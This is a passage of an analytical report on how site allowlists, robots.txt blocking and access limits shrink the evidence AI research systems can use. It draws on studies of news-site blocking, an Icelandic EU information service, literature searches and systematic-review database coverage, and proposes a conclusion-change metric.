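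Reputable news sites use robots.txt to ask AI programs to stay away far more often than unreliable ones do. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues compared 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites. In May 2025, among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable ones, up from 23% in September 2023, asked at least one AI program to stay away entirely, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (Zhao and Berman, 2025) found that about 75% of the largest American publishers had blocked AI crawlers at some point from mid-2023. Weekly visits to those sites then fell by about 7%, and some publishers lifted the block in 2024, so the trend can reverse.

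News sites restrict AI systems more often than most sites do, though. Many of these rules apply to crawlers that collect training data, whereas a research system fetches pages when a user asks a question. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) found that 45% of the reputable news sites had rules against the program that ChatGPT uses for such fetches, compared with 6.5% of sites across the general web. Prominent sites also restrict OpenAI's training crawler more often, with 25.2% of the thousand most visited sites doing so, compared with 13.4% of the top 100,000. A list of well-known sites will therefore tend to lose more of its entries than a random selection would.

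Search results can hide this loss, because publishers that block AI programs usually still want visitors from search engines. According to *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026), nearly seven times as many websites blocked AI crawlers as blocked traditional search crawlers between July 2025 and January 2026. Cloudflare, which handles over 16% of internet traffic, began blocking AI crawlers by default in July 2025. So a research system may find a page in the search results and read its title and snippet, but fail to open it.

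How much robots.txt blocking reduces coverage depends on the vendor. In tests between September and November 2026, Chen and colleagues found that Anthropic's fetcher checked robots.txt before 99.9% of its page requests. They saw no robots.txt requests from OpenAI's fetcher and none that they could trace to xAI's. OpenAI says the file's rules "may not apply" when a person starts the fetch. Counts of robots.txt blocks therefore overstate the coverage that OpenAI and xAI lose. Some news outlets also block every popular AI crawler except one, whose owner pays them for a licence. As a result, two systems with the same allowlist can have different usable sources.

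Reputable sites block AI crawlers in their robots.txt files much more often than misinformation sites do, but when blocking is measured by outright server refusals, the gap shrinks or disappears, depending on the crawler. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues requested each site's homepage under the names of two Anthropic crawlers. For ClaudeBot, 24.8% of reputable sites and 25.6% of misinformation sites refused. For Anthropic-AI, 18.0% and 10.2% did.

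Zhang's fetch test gives an idea of the combined effect. It included 4,795 addresses that a set of expert-checked answers had cited as sources. Only 52.1% returned code 200, and 23.2% of those lacked usable content, which leaves

$$0.521 \times (1 - 0.232) \approx 40\%$$

of the cited addresses with usable text. Some of the others were simply dead links, but 25.7% of all the addresses refused the program. Among the pages that returned code 200 and turned out to be a block or a robot test, 67% came from four hosts: Scribd, MDPI, BioMed Central and Springer. MDPI and BioMed Central publish research that anyone may read free of charge, so a journal's being open to people doesn't mean that software can read it.

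Zhang used a deliberately simple program, and commercial systems may do better. When he retried the refused pages with an automated browser, 43.5% returned HTTP code 200 (success), though not all of those would have had the right content. Commercial vendors may also have licences or stored copies.

When a page is blocked, an open run can often get the same finding from another site. A restricted run has fewer alternatives, and on a very short list there may be none. However, if reputable sites block the system and unreliable ones don't, the open run's replacements may be worse than the original pages, and an allowlist keeps those replacements out.

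### The semaglutide list, finding by finding

OpenAI's sample question asks how semaglutide is used to treat diabetes, and a good answer would cover its side effects. The five permitted entries are PubMed, ClinicalTrials.gov, the WHO, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the FDA. To judge this list, an operator might write down some findings that the answer should contain and look for each one:

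| Finding | Most obvious source | Is that source permitted? | Permitted places to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The European Medicines Agency's 2025 conclusion on a rare eye condition | The agency's own site | No | WHO safety notices, PubMed abstracts |
| Loss of lean body mass in a trial | The full journal article | No, only its abstract | Trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov |
| Warnings in the official US prescribing information | The FDA's database of drug labels | Perhaps not | Announcements on the FDA's main site |
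| Patients' own descriptions of weakness | Forums such as Reddit | No | Abstracts of interview studies on PubMed |

The last column shows where a finding could be, but the operator would have to open the pages to check. Still, the table shows why it isn't enough to ask which documents the list excludes. For example, the European agency concluded that semaglutide can, very rarely, cause an eye condition called NAION, in which the optic nerve loses part of its blood supply. The list excludes the agency's own announcement, but if a WHO notice reports the same conclusion, the finding is still available and the report loses nothing important.

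A listed source may also match a finding only partly. For example, a PubMed abstract might report that patients on semaglutide developed the condition more often than others. This is good evidence of a link, but the abstract doesn't include the regulator's judgement that the evidence was strong enough to call the condition a side effect. An operator who treats the two as the same finding will overestimate the list's coverage.

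For lean body mass, PubMed may well have an entry for the right trial, but the abstract may omit the finding, because abstracts concentrate on the main results and body composition is often a secondary one. The document is then counted as available even though the finding is missing.

The FDA row depends on how the filter handles subdomains. OpenAI's documentation advises entering a domain in the form "openai.com", which includes its subdomains, but the sample list has "www.fda.gov". The database of drug labels is at accessdata.fda.gov, which is a subdomain of fda.gov but not of www.fda.gov. If the filter allows only www.fda.gov and its subdomains, the system cannot read the labels, even though the operator thought the site was permitted. The same applies to the WHO's publications archive at iris.who.int. Entering "fda.gov" and "who.int" would include both databases.

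The useful measure here is reachable recall, the share of relevant findings that appear on at least one permitted site. If a check found only the first two of the table's four findings on permitted sites, reachable recall would be 50%, even though the list excludes the most obvious source for both. No system restricted to that list could find more than half of the findings, however well it searched.

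Niwa and colleagues' data show the gap between documents and findings on a larger scale. Their allowlist yielded at least one candidate page for all but two of 1,913 claims. An operator who counted only whether a search returned something would have put coverage at 99.9%, but annotators could not settle 559 of the claims (29.2%) from the pages they had. The allowlist was not the only cause, because the researchers also left out PDF files and looked at no more than ten pages per claim. They did not repeat the exercise on the open web for comparison.

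### When a short list loses nothing

In the same data, approved sources were enough for the annotators to confirm or refute 1,179 of the claims, or 62%. One of these claims was that calling an ambulance in Japan normally costs money. An approved page stated that the service is free, so searching more sites would not have improved the answer. The health ministry's site supplied the most pages of evidence.

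An institution's decision usually determines the answer to narrow questions of this kind. The FDA decides which uses of semaglutide it has approved, so its own site is the best source for that question, and a forum can at best repeat what the site says. But no institution decides whether semaglutide causes muscle loss. That answer depends on evidence from many sources, so each omission matters more.

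A small change of wording can turn a question with one official answer, such as "Which warnings does the US label carry?", into one without, such as "What are the risks?" The label is a natural place to start on both.

Even for a narrow question, the official page has to be readable and current. Chen and colleagues found that Anthropic's and xAI's services could keep answering from an old copy for a day or more after a page had changed. After the researchers repaired a test page that had failed once, Anthropic's service kept reporting it as broken for as long as they checked, up to about 11 hours. A system restricted to one site cannot check another source in the meantime.

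## How much evidence do source restrictions remove from AI research?

Researchers can directly measure what a source restriction removes by asking an AI system the same questions with and without the restriction. Few have done this, and tests of a system confined to medical, legal or encyclopedia sites are especially hard to find. The best evidence comes from an Icelandic public information service, a test of blocking forums and similar sites, and a literature search run with and without a library login. The measured losses differ greatly, partly because some restrictions were much stricter than others and the researchers counted different things.

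### One vetted archive against the web

*Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of generating answers for Evrópuvefur, a University of Iceland service that answers the public's questions about the European Union. The service is government-funded but editorially independent. The researchers made the comparison before the service relaunched, while Iceland was preparing for an August 2026 referendum on whether to resume talks on joining the EU.

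In archive mode, software retrieved the closest matches from about 670 articles that experts wrote for the service between 2011 and 2013, and a Gemini model based its answer on them. In web mode, the model ran its own searches. Its prompt listed trusted sites to prefer, so the search was not completely open, but no software enforced the list.

No real user questions existed yet, so the researchers had a language model write 287 questions from the public debate, and each mode answered all of them. Five reviewers then checked 262 archive answers and 187 web answers, scoring each on seven yes-or-no criteria and flagging any cited source they considered unfit. The reviewers, whom the paper calls domain experts, were social science students with a background in European affairs, from bachelor's to doctoral level.

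Web answers addressed the question in 91.5% of evaluations, and archive answers in 48.5%. For 179 questions, reviewers checked both versions. Web mode answered 82 of these that archive mode did not, and archive mode answered 8 that web mode did not. On balance, restricting the model to the archive therefore cost

$$\frac{82 - 8}{179} \approx 41 \text{ percentage points}$$

in the share of questions answered. This isn't a loss of recall, because an answer counts in full however many of the relevant findings it leaves out.

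The reviewers knew which mode had produced each answer. When two of them scored the same answer, they agreed only 66% of the time on whether it addressed the question. Random disagreement would tend to shrink a gap like this one, so the real difference is probably large, but the exact figure is uncertain.

An archive of 670 articles is also a far stricter limit than most allowlists. PubMed alone is vastly larger and keeps growing, whereas nobody had updated the Icelandic archive since 2013. Einarsson and colleagues attribute part of the gap to the archive's age, but the results by question type only partly fit this explanation. Archive mode failed most often on positions in the current debate (59%), as one would expect, but almost as often on historical context (55%). It did best on questions about the 2026 referendum itself, with 31% unanswered, though there were only 12 such questions.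 The archive's small size and choice of topics probably mattered too, so updating it might not close the gap.

Of the archive answers that failed to address the question, 87% stated that Evrópuvefur's material did not contain enough information, as the prompt had instructed. Similar statements appeared in 70% of all archive answers. That is more than the share that failed, so many answers that reviewers accepted also included one. A system behind an allowlist could follow a similar instruction, but it would be harder to apply. The Icelandic model was given a few numbered articles and could check whether they covered the question, while a filtered search gives little sign of what the filter removed.

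### What the extra coverage rests on

The web answers had better coverage, but they also cited sources that the reviewers would not have used. The reviewers flagged at least one source in 65 of the 187 web answers (35%). Of the 110 flags, 87 were for untrustworthiness and 23 for irrelevance. In their written comments, the reviewers most often complained that a page came from a partisan outlet, that it was an opinion piece, or that the answer should have cited the primary source.

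Suppose an operator refuses to count any answer with a flagged source. About 93% of the unflagged web answers addressed the question, so the share of web answers that both addressed it and had no flagged source was roughly

$$\frac{187 - 65}{187} \times 0.93 \approx 61\%$$

The archive's figure was 48.5%, so web mode's lead shrinks from 43 points to about 12. This standard is harsh, because web answers cited 5.8 sources on average and one bad source doesn't necessarily make the answer bad. But the smaller lead shows how much the loss from a restriction depends on what the operator would accept without one.

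The flags are individual opinions. Two reviewers independently flagged a source in only six answers, too few to estimate how often they would agree. Reviewers flagged articles in 6% of the archive answers, but they judged those articles only on whether they were outdated, so this figure and the 35% measure different things.

### A trusted list that nobody enforces

In April 2026 the researchers also ran an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a system to see what that part contributes. They asked the 287 questions in web mode twice, once with the list of trusted sites in the prompt and once without it. Of the 574 requests, 549 produced an answer. Listed sites accounted for 21% of the 1,183 citations with the list and 12% of the 1,330 citations without it.

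Einarsson and colleagues conclude that the list steered the model only weakly, and about four in five citations went to other sites even with the list in place. Converting the percentages to counts shows that adding the list raised citations to listed sites from about 160 to 250, while citations to other sites fell from about 1,170 to 935. The model therefore cited fewer sources overall, 4.3 per answer with the list compared with 4.9 without it. Each version ran only once, so some of this may be chance, but even a request that isn't enforced may somewhat reduce the breadth of sources.

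These figures don't measure the effect of an enforced allowlist, because the model was free to use other sites and the prompt explicitly permitted other reputable sources where the list fell short. Under enforcement, the model would look for replacements on the listed sites and would sometimes find the same facts there, so the 12% does not mean that 88% of the evidence would be lost.

An off-list citation is not necessarily untrustworthy either, as Einarsson and colleagues stress. Their own list, which they print in full, makes the point better than they do. It has nearly 100 entries, including EU institutions, Icelandic ministries, foreign statistics offices and an Irish fishing magazine. It does not include RÚV, Iceland's public broadcaster, which is the country's most widely used news source and the one that the surveyed public considers most politically independent. It also omits Vísir,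 a mainstream news site. With the list in the prompt, the model cited RÚV 50 times and Vísir 107 times, and these 157 citations make up about a sixth of everything the study counted as off-list. (Vísir also publishes opinion pieces by members of the public, and the reviewers objected to several of those.)

Presence on the list is also an imperfect guide. The list includes Wikipedia, marked as suitable only for orientation, but reviewers complained about Wikipedia citations in six comments. A strict filter based on this list would have allowed Wikipedia and excluded the national broadcaster.

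### How much two runs of one system can differ

Einarsson and colleagues also used a national survey of media use to check who reads the Icelandic news outlets the model cited. In web mode's original answers to the 287 questions, 57% of the citations they could match to the survey went to outlets with right-leaning audiences, and the model never cited RÚV. The survey covers only an outlet's readers, so it can't show whether a particular article was slanted.

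In the ablation, this tilt disappeared. The combined audience of the cited outlets matched the population politically, whether or not the prompt contained the list, and the model cited RÚV 50 times in each version. The model, questions and search tool were unchanged. The researchers identify only two differences: the ablation made the model return its citations in a fixed format, and the runs took place a few days apart.

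So changing the output format or waiting a few days altered the mix of news sources more than removing the trusted list did. An operator who runs the open version in one set-up in June and the restricted version in another in July could easily mistake this kind of variation for an effect of the list. Measuring coverage loss therefore requires running both versions with identical settings at about the same time, and repeating the open run to see how much the results vary on their own.

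### Blocking eight sites

The Cornell Tech researchers tested a much milder restriction in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*. They ran their 176 questions through Co-STORM with and without a blocklist of the eight user-generated platforms that an attacker could edit, such as Reddit and Wikipedia.

| Average per question | No blocklist | Eight sites blocked | Change |
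|---|---|---|---|
| Different URLs retrieved | 12.5 | 10.2 | −18% |
| Entries in the system's notes | 17.1 | 15.2 | −11% |
| Citations in the report | 14.9 | 12.9 | −13% |
| Words in the report | 547 | 514 | −6% |
| Quality score (1 to 5) | 4.30 | 4.26 | −1% |

Before the block, Co-STORM had retrieved 2.1 user-generated pages per question. After it, the number of URLs fell by 2.3, so Co-STORM replaced none of the pages it lost. It did not run additional searches and wrote its report from fewer sources. The small extra drop may be due to chance, or some of the blocked pages may have prompted searches that led to other pages.

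Whether removed results are replaced probably depends on where the filter acts. The researchers put their filter around Co-STORM's search tool, so it seems to have deleted results after the search engine chose them. A search engine that applies the blocklist itself can return the next-best pages instead. Two systems with identical blocklists could therefore lose quite different amounts of evidence. A system that searches until it has enough material might also lose less than one that follows a fixed schedule.

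The paper's abstract says that dropping user-generated content "degrades the quality of generated reports". Measured quality fell by 0.04 points on a five-point scale, and a separate measure of source variety fell only from 0.604 to 0.585. The paper reports no margin of error for either. It also warns that both measures respond poorly to a change of sources, since a model can write an equally polished report from fewer of them. The warning is fair, but it means the abstract's claim depends on the lower source counts and the plausible argument that forums contain expertise that other sites lack. The study did not check which findings had disappeared from the reports.

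How much a blocklist removes also depends on the questions. Many were about tasks such as cancelling a subscription, where other customers' advice is often the best available. For questions about weight-loss supplements, hardly any user-generated page turned up repeatedly, and the researchers suspect that health authorities' sites dominate those searches. A blocklist would probably remove less there. The researchers tested the blocklist only on Co-STORM. OmniThink retrieves only about six pages per question, so it has fewer to lose.

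### The same literature, with and without a login

Neither of these studies could calculate recall, because neither had a list of what the system should have found. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) used such a list. An earlier review, led by one of the same researchers, had identified 102 peer-reviewed articles that mention the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern linked to severe storms in western Europe. The researchers asked two AI agents to find these articles: OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, which run on the user's own computer and can control a browser. Each agent searched twice with the same prompt, once without any login and once after a researcher had signed in to the University of Manchester's library subscriptions.

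| Agent | Found without login | Found with login | Difference in recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 42 of 102 (41%) | 82 of 102 (80%) | 39 points |
| Claude Code | 15 of 102 (15%) | 79 of 102 (77%) | 63 points |

This is the clearest measurement of lost recall in the group, although the restriction was on access rather than a list of sites. Most of the gain came from journals on Wiley's platform, where Codex went from 21 articles to 53 and Claude Code from 12 to 53. An operator who put Wiley on an allowlist without arranging access would still miss most of its articles on this topic.

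Articles of the American Meteorological Society are free to read a year after publication, but the society's website refused Claude Code's automated requests, and without a login Claude Code found none of the 11 articles there. Codex was able to access the site and found 8. A publisher's objection sometimes seems to make its pages less likely to be used even when the site doesn't refuse requests. According to *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026), Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, are less likely to retrieve pages from sites that block Google's AI crawler, even though they technically have access.

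The type of index also matters. A search for "Spanish plume" returned 183 results in Google Scholar, which searches full texts, and 11 in Web of Science, which covers only titles, abstracts and keywords. Not all of the 183 are relevant, but the gap suggests that source lists relying on collections of abstracts, such as PubMed in OpenAI's sample, may miss relevant papers.

The task exaggerates this problem somewhat, because the agents had to find every article containing an exact phrase, and 84 of the 102 articles mention it only in passing. A literature review would lose little by missing most of those. But AI tools also missed important articles. In a broader comparison that did not control logins uniformly, each of five tools found between 4 and 12 of the 18 articles that discuss the Spanish plume in any depth. Each agent in the login test ran only once per condition, so chance could explain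 a difference of a few articles, but hardly a gain of 40 or 64.

### What a narrower list would have cost

Another way to estimate losses is to take a list that somebody has already used and work out what a shorter version would have missed. The data of Niwa and colleagues on Japanese fact-checking allow this. Their annotators used 667 different pages from the 1,397 permitted domains as evidence. The paper gives the number of pages by type of site, so one can remove types and count what remains:

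| Permitted sites | Evidence pages kept | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The full list | 667 | 100% |
| The narrower list from the pilot | 587 | 88% |
| National and local government, universities | 292 | 44% |
| National government only | 205 | 31% |

The two groups of sites that the researchers added after their pilot supplied 80 of the pages, or 12%. Allowing only official and academic sites, which many operators would consider a sensible starting point, would have excluded more than half of the pages. Sites under Japan's company domain ending, .co.jp, alone supplied 172 pages. Many questions concerned products, and a company is a good source on what it sells.

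These shares do not measure recall. The annotators stopped reading once a page settled the claim, so a page further down, perhaps on a government site, might have settled it equally well. The true loss from a narrower list is therefore probably smaller than the table suggests. But the 100% in the first row covers only evidence on the full list, and the rest of the web might have added more.

We can make a similar calculation for an allowlist containing only Wikipedia. *LLMpedia* (2026) describes an encyclopedia written by a language model from what it retained in training. In a random sample of 1,000 of its articles, 433 covered subjects absent from Wikipedia. The researchers searched the web for evidence on these subjects and opened full pages only from sites that scored at least 60 out of 100 for quality. Unfamiliar sites ending in .edu, .gov or .org scored 70 by default, while most other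 unfamiliar sites scored 35, so the filter excluded much of the commercial web. The researchers still found usable evidence for 311 of the 433 subjects.

For about 31% of the sample, a search with a moderately strict quality filter found usable evidence on a subject that had no Wikipedia article. The standard for "usable" was low, since about 42% of the claims the researchers then checked remained unverifiable. Wikipedia may also mention a subject in an article about something else. Because the researchers did not search without the filter, their results do not show how many of the other 122 subjects had evidence only on excluded sites.

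### Do more reputable sources give better answers?

A restriction could be worthwhile despite the lost evidence if what remains leads to better answers, and the Icelandic study offers some support for this. Among the answers that addressed the question, reviewers considered 87% of those from the archive publishable with minor edits, compared with 72% of those from the web. They also rated the archive's sources as relevant more often (78% compared with 65%). The difference in factual accuracy (89% compared with 85%) was not statistically significant.

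This comparison favors archive mode because the two modes are compared on different sets of questions. Archive mode did not answer questions that its articles did not cover, and these may well have been the harder ones. Einarsson and colleagues treat the result as exploratory for this reason. A fairer test would compare the two modes only on questions that both answered.

Evidence from health questions is less encouraging. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) entered 3,611 health questions into Google and examined the resulting AI Overviews. They scored the cited pages on two established checklists for health websites, which include items such as whether a page names its authors, gives dates and discloses funding. A language model then graded each answer for accuracy and completeness against criteria written by physicians.

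The quality of the sources barely correlated with the quality of the answers. The correlation was −0.05 for one checklist and 0.10 for the other, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Overviews that cited no sources scored about as well as those that did. Omissions accounted for 89% of the points lost on accuracy, and false statements for 11%.

One explanation Agnoli and colleagues consider is that the model answers mainly from what it learned in training and finds citations to match. If so, limiting it to better sites would improve the citations more than the answers. They still suggest that Google should favour academic and government sites over commercial ones. That might make answers easier to check, but their correlations give little reason to expect more accurate or complete answers.

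This study did not restrict any sources, so it is only indirect evidence of what an allowlist would do. The checklists measure how well a page is documented, and a well-documented page can still be wrong or omit what the patient needs. An AI Overview also averages only 283 words, far fewer than a research report. A research system that reads dozens of pages over many rounds probably depends more on its sources, so good sources would help it more and losing them to an allowlist would hurt it more.

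## When does missing evidence change the conclusion?

A report can lose a lot of evidence and still reach the same conclusion, so an operator can't judge how much harm a source list does from the coverage loss alone. Medical researchers have studied this for decades because searching each extra database takes time, and they wanted to know whether it was worth it. They work with systematic reviews, in which reviewers try to answer one specific question by collecting every study that meets preset criteria. Reviewers often combine the results in a meta-analysis, a weighted average in which larger and more precise studies count for more.

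### What each database finds

In *Optimal database combinations for literature searches in systematic reviews*, Bramer, Rethlefsen and colleagues (2017) checked which databases had found the 1,746 articles used in 58 published systematic reviews. Wichor Bramer, a medical librarian in Rotterdam, had run the searches for those reviews and kept the results. The databases included MEDLINE, which is the largest part of PubMed, and Embase, a similar medical index that requires a subscription.

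| Databases searched | Articles found | Lowest share for any review | Reviews with nothing missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Scholar | 34.4% | 8.3% | 5.2% |
| MEDLINE | 78.8% | 50.0% | 8.6% |
| Embase | 85.9% | 45.8% | 13.8% |
| Embase and MEDLINE | 92.8% | 66.7% | 24.1% |
| Those two and Google Scholar | 95.9% | 78.9% | 41.4% |
| Those three and Web of Science | 98.3% | 78.9% | 74.1% |

Google Scholar did badly partly because Bramer usually took only its first 200 results. It still found 37 articles that no other database search found.

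Average coverage is a poor guide to coverage in any single review. Embase and MEDLINE together found 92.8% of the articles overall, but they found at least 95% in only about half of the reviews, and in one review they missed a third. Similarly, an operator's average coverage over many questions is a poor guide to coverage for a single user's question.

These percentages also slightly overstate coverage, because they are based only on articles that at least one database search found. The reviews used 84 more articles that no database search had retrieved. With those included, the best combination found 1,716 of 1,830 articles, or 94%.

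A search can miss an article that is in the database. Bramer's Embase searches included MEDLINE's records, yet searching MEDLINE separately turned up 69 articles that every other search had missed, probably because the two databases label articles with different subject terms. *Rapid reviews may produce different results to systematic reviews* (Marshall et al., 2019) cites an analysis of 120 reviews in which MEDLINE contained 92.3% of the relevant articles but the searches found only 72.6%. For a source list, the 92.3% corresponds to reachable recall and the 72.6% to what a run retrieves.

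### How often the conclusion changed

In *Abbreviated literature searches were viable alternatives to comprehensive searches*, Nussbaumer-Streit, Klerings and colleagues (2018) tested whether missing articles would change reviews' conclusions, which Bramer and his colleagues did not check. Nussbaumer-Streit's team picked 60 reviews at random from Cochrane, an international organisation that publishes systematic reviews of health care. They repeated the searches in 14 shorter versions, using every combination of MEDLINE, Embase and CENTRAL (Cochrane's register of trials), with and without checking the reference lists of the studies found.

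When a shorter search missed studies, the researchers recalculated the meta-analysis without them and asked the review's authors whether their conclusion would change. The study's protocol, *Assessing the validity of abbreviated literature searches for rapid reviews* (Nussbaumer-Streit, Klerings and colleagues, 2016), lists four options for an author who said yes: a less definite conclusion, no conclusion, a tentative reversal or an outright reversal.

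When the search used only Embase, 27% of the conclusions changed. When it used all three databases and the reference lists, 8% changed. Both figures include conclusions that only became less certain. Opposite conclusions were much rarer, at about 2% (one review in 60) when the search combined two databases, or one database with reference lists.

The researchers had set 10% as the highest acceptable rate because medical guideline writers had told them in a survey that they could tolerate about that much risk of a wrong answer. The 8% rate didn't pass because, with only 60 reviews, its confidence interval ran from 3% to 18%, so the true rate could well have been above the limit.

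The 27% probably overstates what a normal Embase user would lose. *Abbreviated and comprehensive literature searches led to identical or very similar effect estimates* (Ewald, Klerings and colleagues, 2020) used the same searches and explains that the team had removed all MEDLINE records from the Embase results to keep the two databases separate. The judging also wasn't blind, since under the protocol the authors who judged the new results received tables highlighting how these differed from their own.

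Ewald and colleagues compared the treatment effects in 47 of the 60 reviews, which avoided the need for human judgement. Depending on the search, 34% to 79% of the effects were identical. In 6% to 13% of the reviews, the effect changed direction or the researchers could no longer calculate it. The effects that changed direction were all weak, and none was statistically significant.

Marshall and colleagues ran a much larger simulation with 2,512 Cochrane meta-analyses. They kept only the studies indexed in PubMed, which removed 11% of the studies. Statistical significance stayed the same in 93.5% of the meta-analyses, disappeared in 2.1% and appeared in 0.6%. No meta-analysis went from a significant benefit to a significant harm or the reverse. Another 3.7% lost every study they had. The typical meta-analysis contained only four studies, so a loss that is small on average can still leave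 some questions with no studies. A reviewer can at least notice this easily and search further.

The simulation assumed that a PubMed search finds everything in PubMed, which is optimistic given the figures for MEDLINE. It also measured changes in only one outcome, while a review's authors weigh several.

### Why a random loss does little harm

A short calculation shows what determines the damage. Let *w* be the share of the total weight in a meta-analysis that the missing studies would have carried. The average of all the studies is then

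$$\bar{x}_{\text{all}} = (1-w)\,\bar{x}_{\text{kept}} + w\,\bar{x}_{\text{lost}}$$

and rearranging gives the error that the loss causes:

$$\bar{x}_{\text{kept}} - \bar{x}_{\text{all}} = w\,(\bar{x}_{\text{kept}} - \bar{x}_{\text{lost}})$$

The error depends on how much weight is missing (*w*) and on how far the missing studies differ from the rest. If the loss is random, the missing studies don't differ from the rest on average, and the main effect is lower precision. The standard error, which measures the uncertainty of the average, grows by a factor of about 1/√(1 − *w*). Losing a random tenth of the evidence therefore increases uncertainty by about 5% (1/√0.9). Ewald and colleagues measured average increases of 2% to 6%.

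A 5% increase in uncertainty matters only to a result that was already borderline. An effect 2.00 standard errors from zero is statistically significant by the usual threshold of 1.96. With 5% more uncertainty, it is 1.90 standard errors from zero and no longer significant. This is why results lost significance more often than they gained it in the PubMed simulation.

Losing a tenth of the studies can change the average more when the missing studies are selected than when they are random. Suppose the remaining studies show an average benefit of 0.03 on some scale, and the missing tenth shows an average harm of 0.30. The full average is 0.9 × 0.03 − 0.1 × 0.30 = −0.003, so the slight benefit disappears when all the studies are included. If the remaining studies showed a benefit of 0.30, the missing tenth would need to show a harm of more than 2.7 to reverse it, which is implausible. A small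 selective loss can therefore reverse a close result but will usually not reverse a clear one.

Missing studies can also carry far more weight than their share of the total number of studies. In one of the reviews that Ewald and colleagues recalculated, five trials had recorded how many patients stopped treatment because of side effects. Two were unpublished and available only from the industry sponsor, and none of the shorter searches found them. These two trials carried 82.5% of the weight in the combined estimate, and leaving them out changed it by a factor of up to 2.39.

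### Leaving out other languages

Restricting a review to publications in English removes evidence that differs from the rest, but this is usually harmless. *Direction and impact of language bias in meta-analyses of controlled trials* removed the non-English trials from 50 meta-analyses. Those trials reported treatment effects that were 16% more favourable on average than the English-language ones. Removing them changed the result by less than 5% in 29 meta-analyses, made the treatment look less beneficial in 16, and made it look more beneficial in 5. The non-English trials were smaller and tended to be less rigorous, so excluding them may have given a better answer in some cases.

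Non-English and unpublished studies are also few. In *Grey literature in systematic reviews*, which examined 129 meta-analyses on children's health, non-English studies made up 4.4% of the total and unpublished studies 1.9%. Leaving out the non-English studies changed the result in four reviews. Dobrescu, Nussbaumer and colleagues (2021) reviewed the research on excluding non-English studies in *Restricting evidence syntheses of interventions to English-language publications* and judged it acceptable in most areas of medicine. The GRADE Working Group (2021) notes in its summary that the exception is complementary and alternative medicine, where more of the research is in other languages. An allowlist of only English-language sites is therefore a greater concern for questions about acupuncture than for questions about statins.

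### When the missing trials share a result

Antidepressant trials are the best-known example of evidence going missing because of what it showed. A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States must report all of its main trials to the FDA, but it doesn't have to publish them in a journal. For *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, Turner and colleagues (2008) obtained the FDA's reviews of trials covering 12 antidepressants and 12,564 patients, then looked for the matching journal articles.

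*Reporting bias in medical research*, a later review of many such cases, gives the counts. The FDA considered 38 of the 74 trials positive, and journals published 37 of them. It considered the other 36 negative or questionable. Of those, 22 were never published, 11 appeared in articles that presented them as positive, and 3 appeared with their disappointing results intact. The share of positive trials was therefore

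$$\frac{38}{74} = 51\% \text{ in the FDA's files}, \qquad \frac{37+11}{37+14} = 94\% \text{ in the journals}$$

The journals lacked 23 of the 74 trials (31%), nearly three times the loss in the PubMed simulation. The size of the loss doesn't explain the result, because if the missing trials had been a random selection, about half of the remaining trials would still have been positive.

Missing trials explain only part of the rise to 94%. If journals had reported all 51 published trials accurately, 37 of them (73%) would have been positive. Misleading articles account for the rest of the rise. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* shows the same problem for fluoxetine. Every trial of the drug was published, yet the effect was 10% smaller in the FDA's data than in the journals. A source list that contains every relevant trial can still give a biased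 answer if it contains only one version of each.

Antidepressants' average advantage over placebo was 0.41 standard deviations in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's files, so the journals exaggerated it by about a third. A reader would conclude from either source that antidepressants work better than placebo, but would reach different conclusions about how well and how reliably they work.

OpenAI's sample allowlist includes PubMed but may not cover the FDA subdomain that holds the drug approval files. A system restricted to this list might read the journals' account of drug trials without the FDA files that correct it. Reading only PubMed's abstracts would make this problem worse. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy of treatments* examined 105 antidepressant trials and found 15 that the FDA considered negative and journals also reported as negative.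 In 5 of these 15, the abstract still concluded that the treatment was effective.

Reporting has improved since then. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) updated the 2008 paper with 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. Journals reported 47% of the negative trials accurately, up from 11% for the older drugs, and the gap in effect size fell from 0.10 to 0.05. When the researchers counted only doses that the FDA had clearly approved, the gap disappeared. The old figures are therefore a poor guide to how much journals exaggerate the benefits of a new drug such as semaglutide, particularly as the update didn't examine side effects.

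### Measuring changed conclusions in AI reports

For AI research systems, the corresponding measure is the conclusion-change rate. It is the share of questions on which an open run and a restricted run reach different overall conclusions, minus the share on which two open runs do:

$$C = D_{\text{open, restricted}} - D_{\text{open, open}}$$

The subtraction removes disagreement that the source list did not cause. Repeated open runs will probably also differ in some of their conclusions, as the shifting mix of news sources in the Icelandic study suggests.

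To compute the rate, an operator first writes down a claim for each question, such as "semaglutide causes harmful muscle loss", and the possible conclusions: yes, probably yes, unclear, probably no, no. The system then answers each question at least twice without the list and once with it, using the same settings in the same week. Before the coders read the reports, someone removes the citations, site names and any mention of a restriction, and shuffles the order, so that the coders don't know which run produced each report. Otherwise, a coder who expects the restricted report to be worse may read more doubt into it. Two people code each report's conclusion separately, and a third settles disagreements.

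As an invented example, suppose an operator does this for 100 questions. The restricted run differs from the first open run on 18 questions, and the second open run differs from the first on 7.

| Compared with the first open run | Restricted run | Second open run | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same direction, less certain | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Same direction, more certain | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Only one of the two reaches a conclusion | 4 | 1 | 3 |
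| Opposite direction | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Any change | 18 | 7 | 11 |

The conclusion-change rate is 18% − 7% = 11 percentage points. Without the second open run, an operator would have attributed all 18 points to the list. The breakdown is worth reporting too, because two reversals may matter more than five reports that became more cautious. The protocol that Nussbaumer-Streit and colleagues used has no equivalent of the row for greater certainty, but the antidepressant trials show why it is needed, because removing the disappointing evidence makes a conclusion firmer.

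One hundred questions give only a rough answer. If no question changed in both comparisons, the 95% confidence interval in percentage points is

$$11 \pm 1.96\sqrt{18 + 7 - \frac{11^2}{100}} \approx 11 \pm 9.6$$

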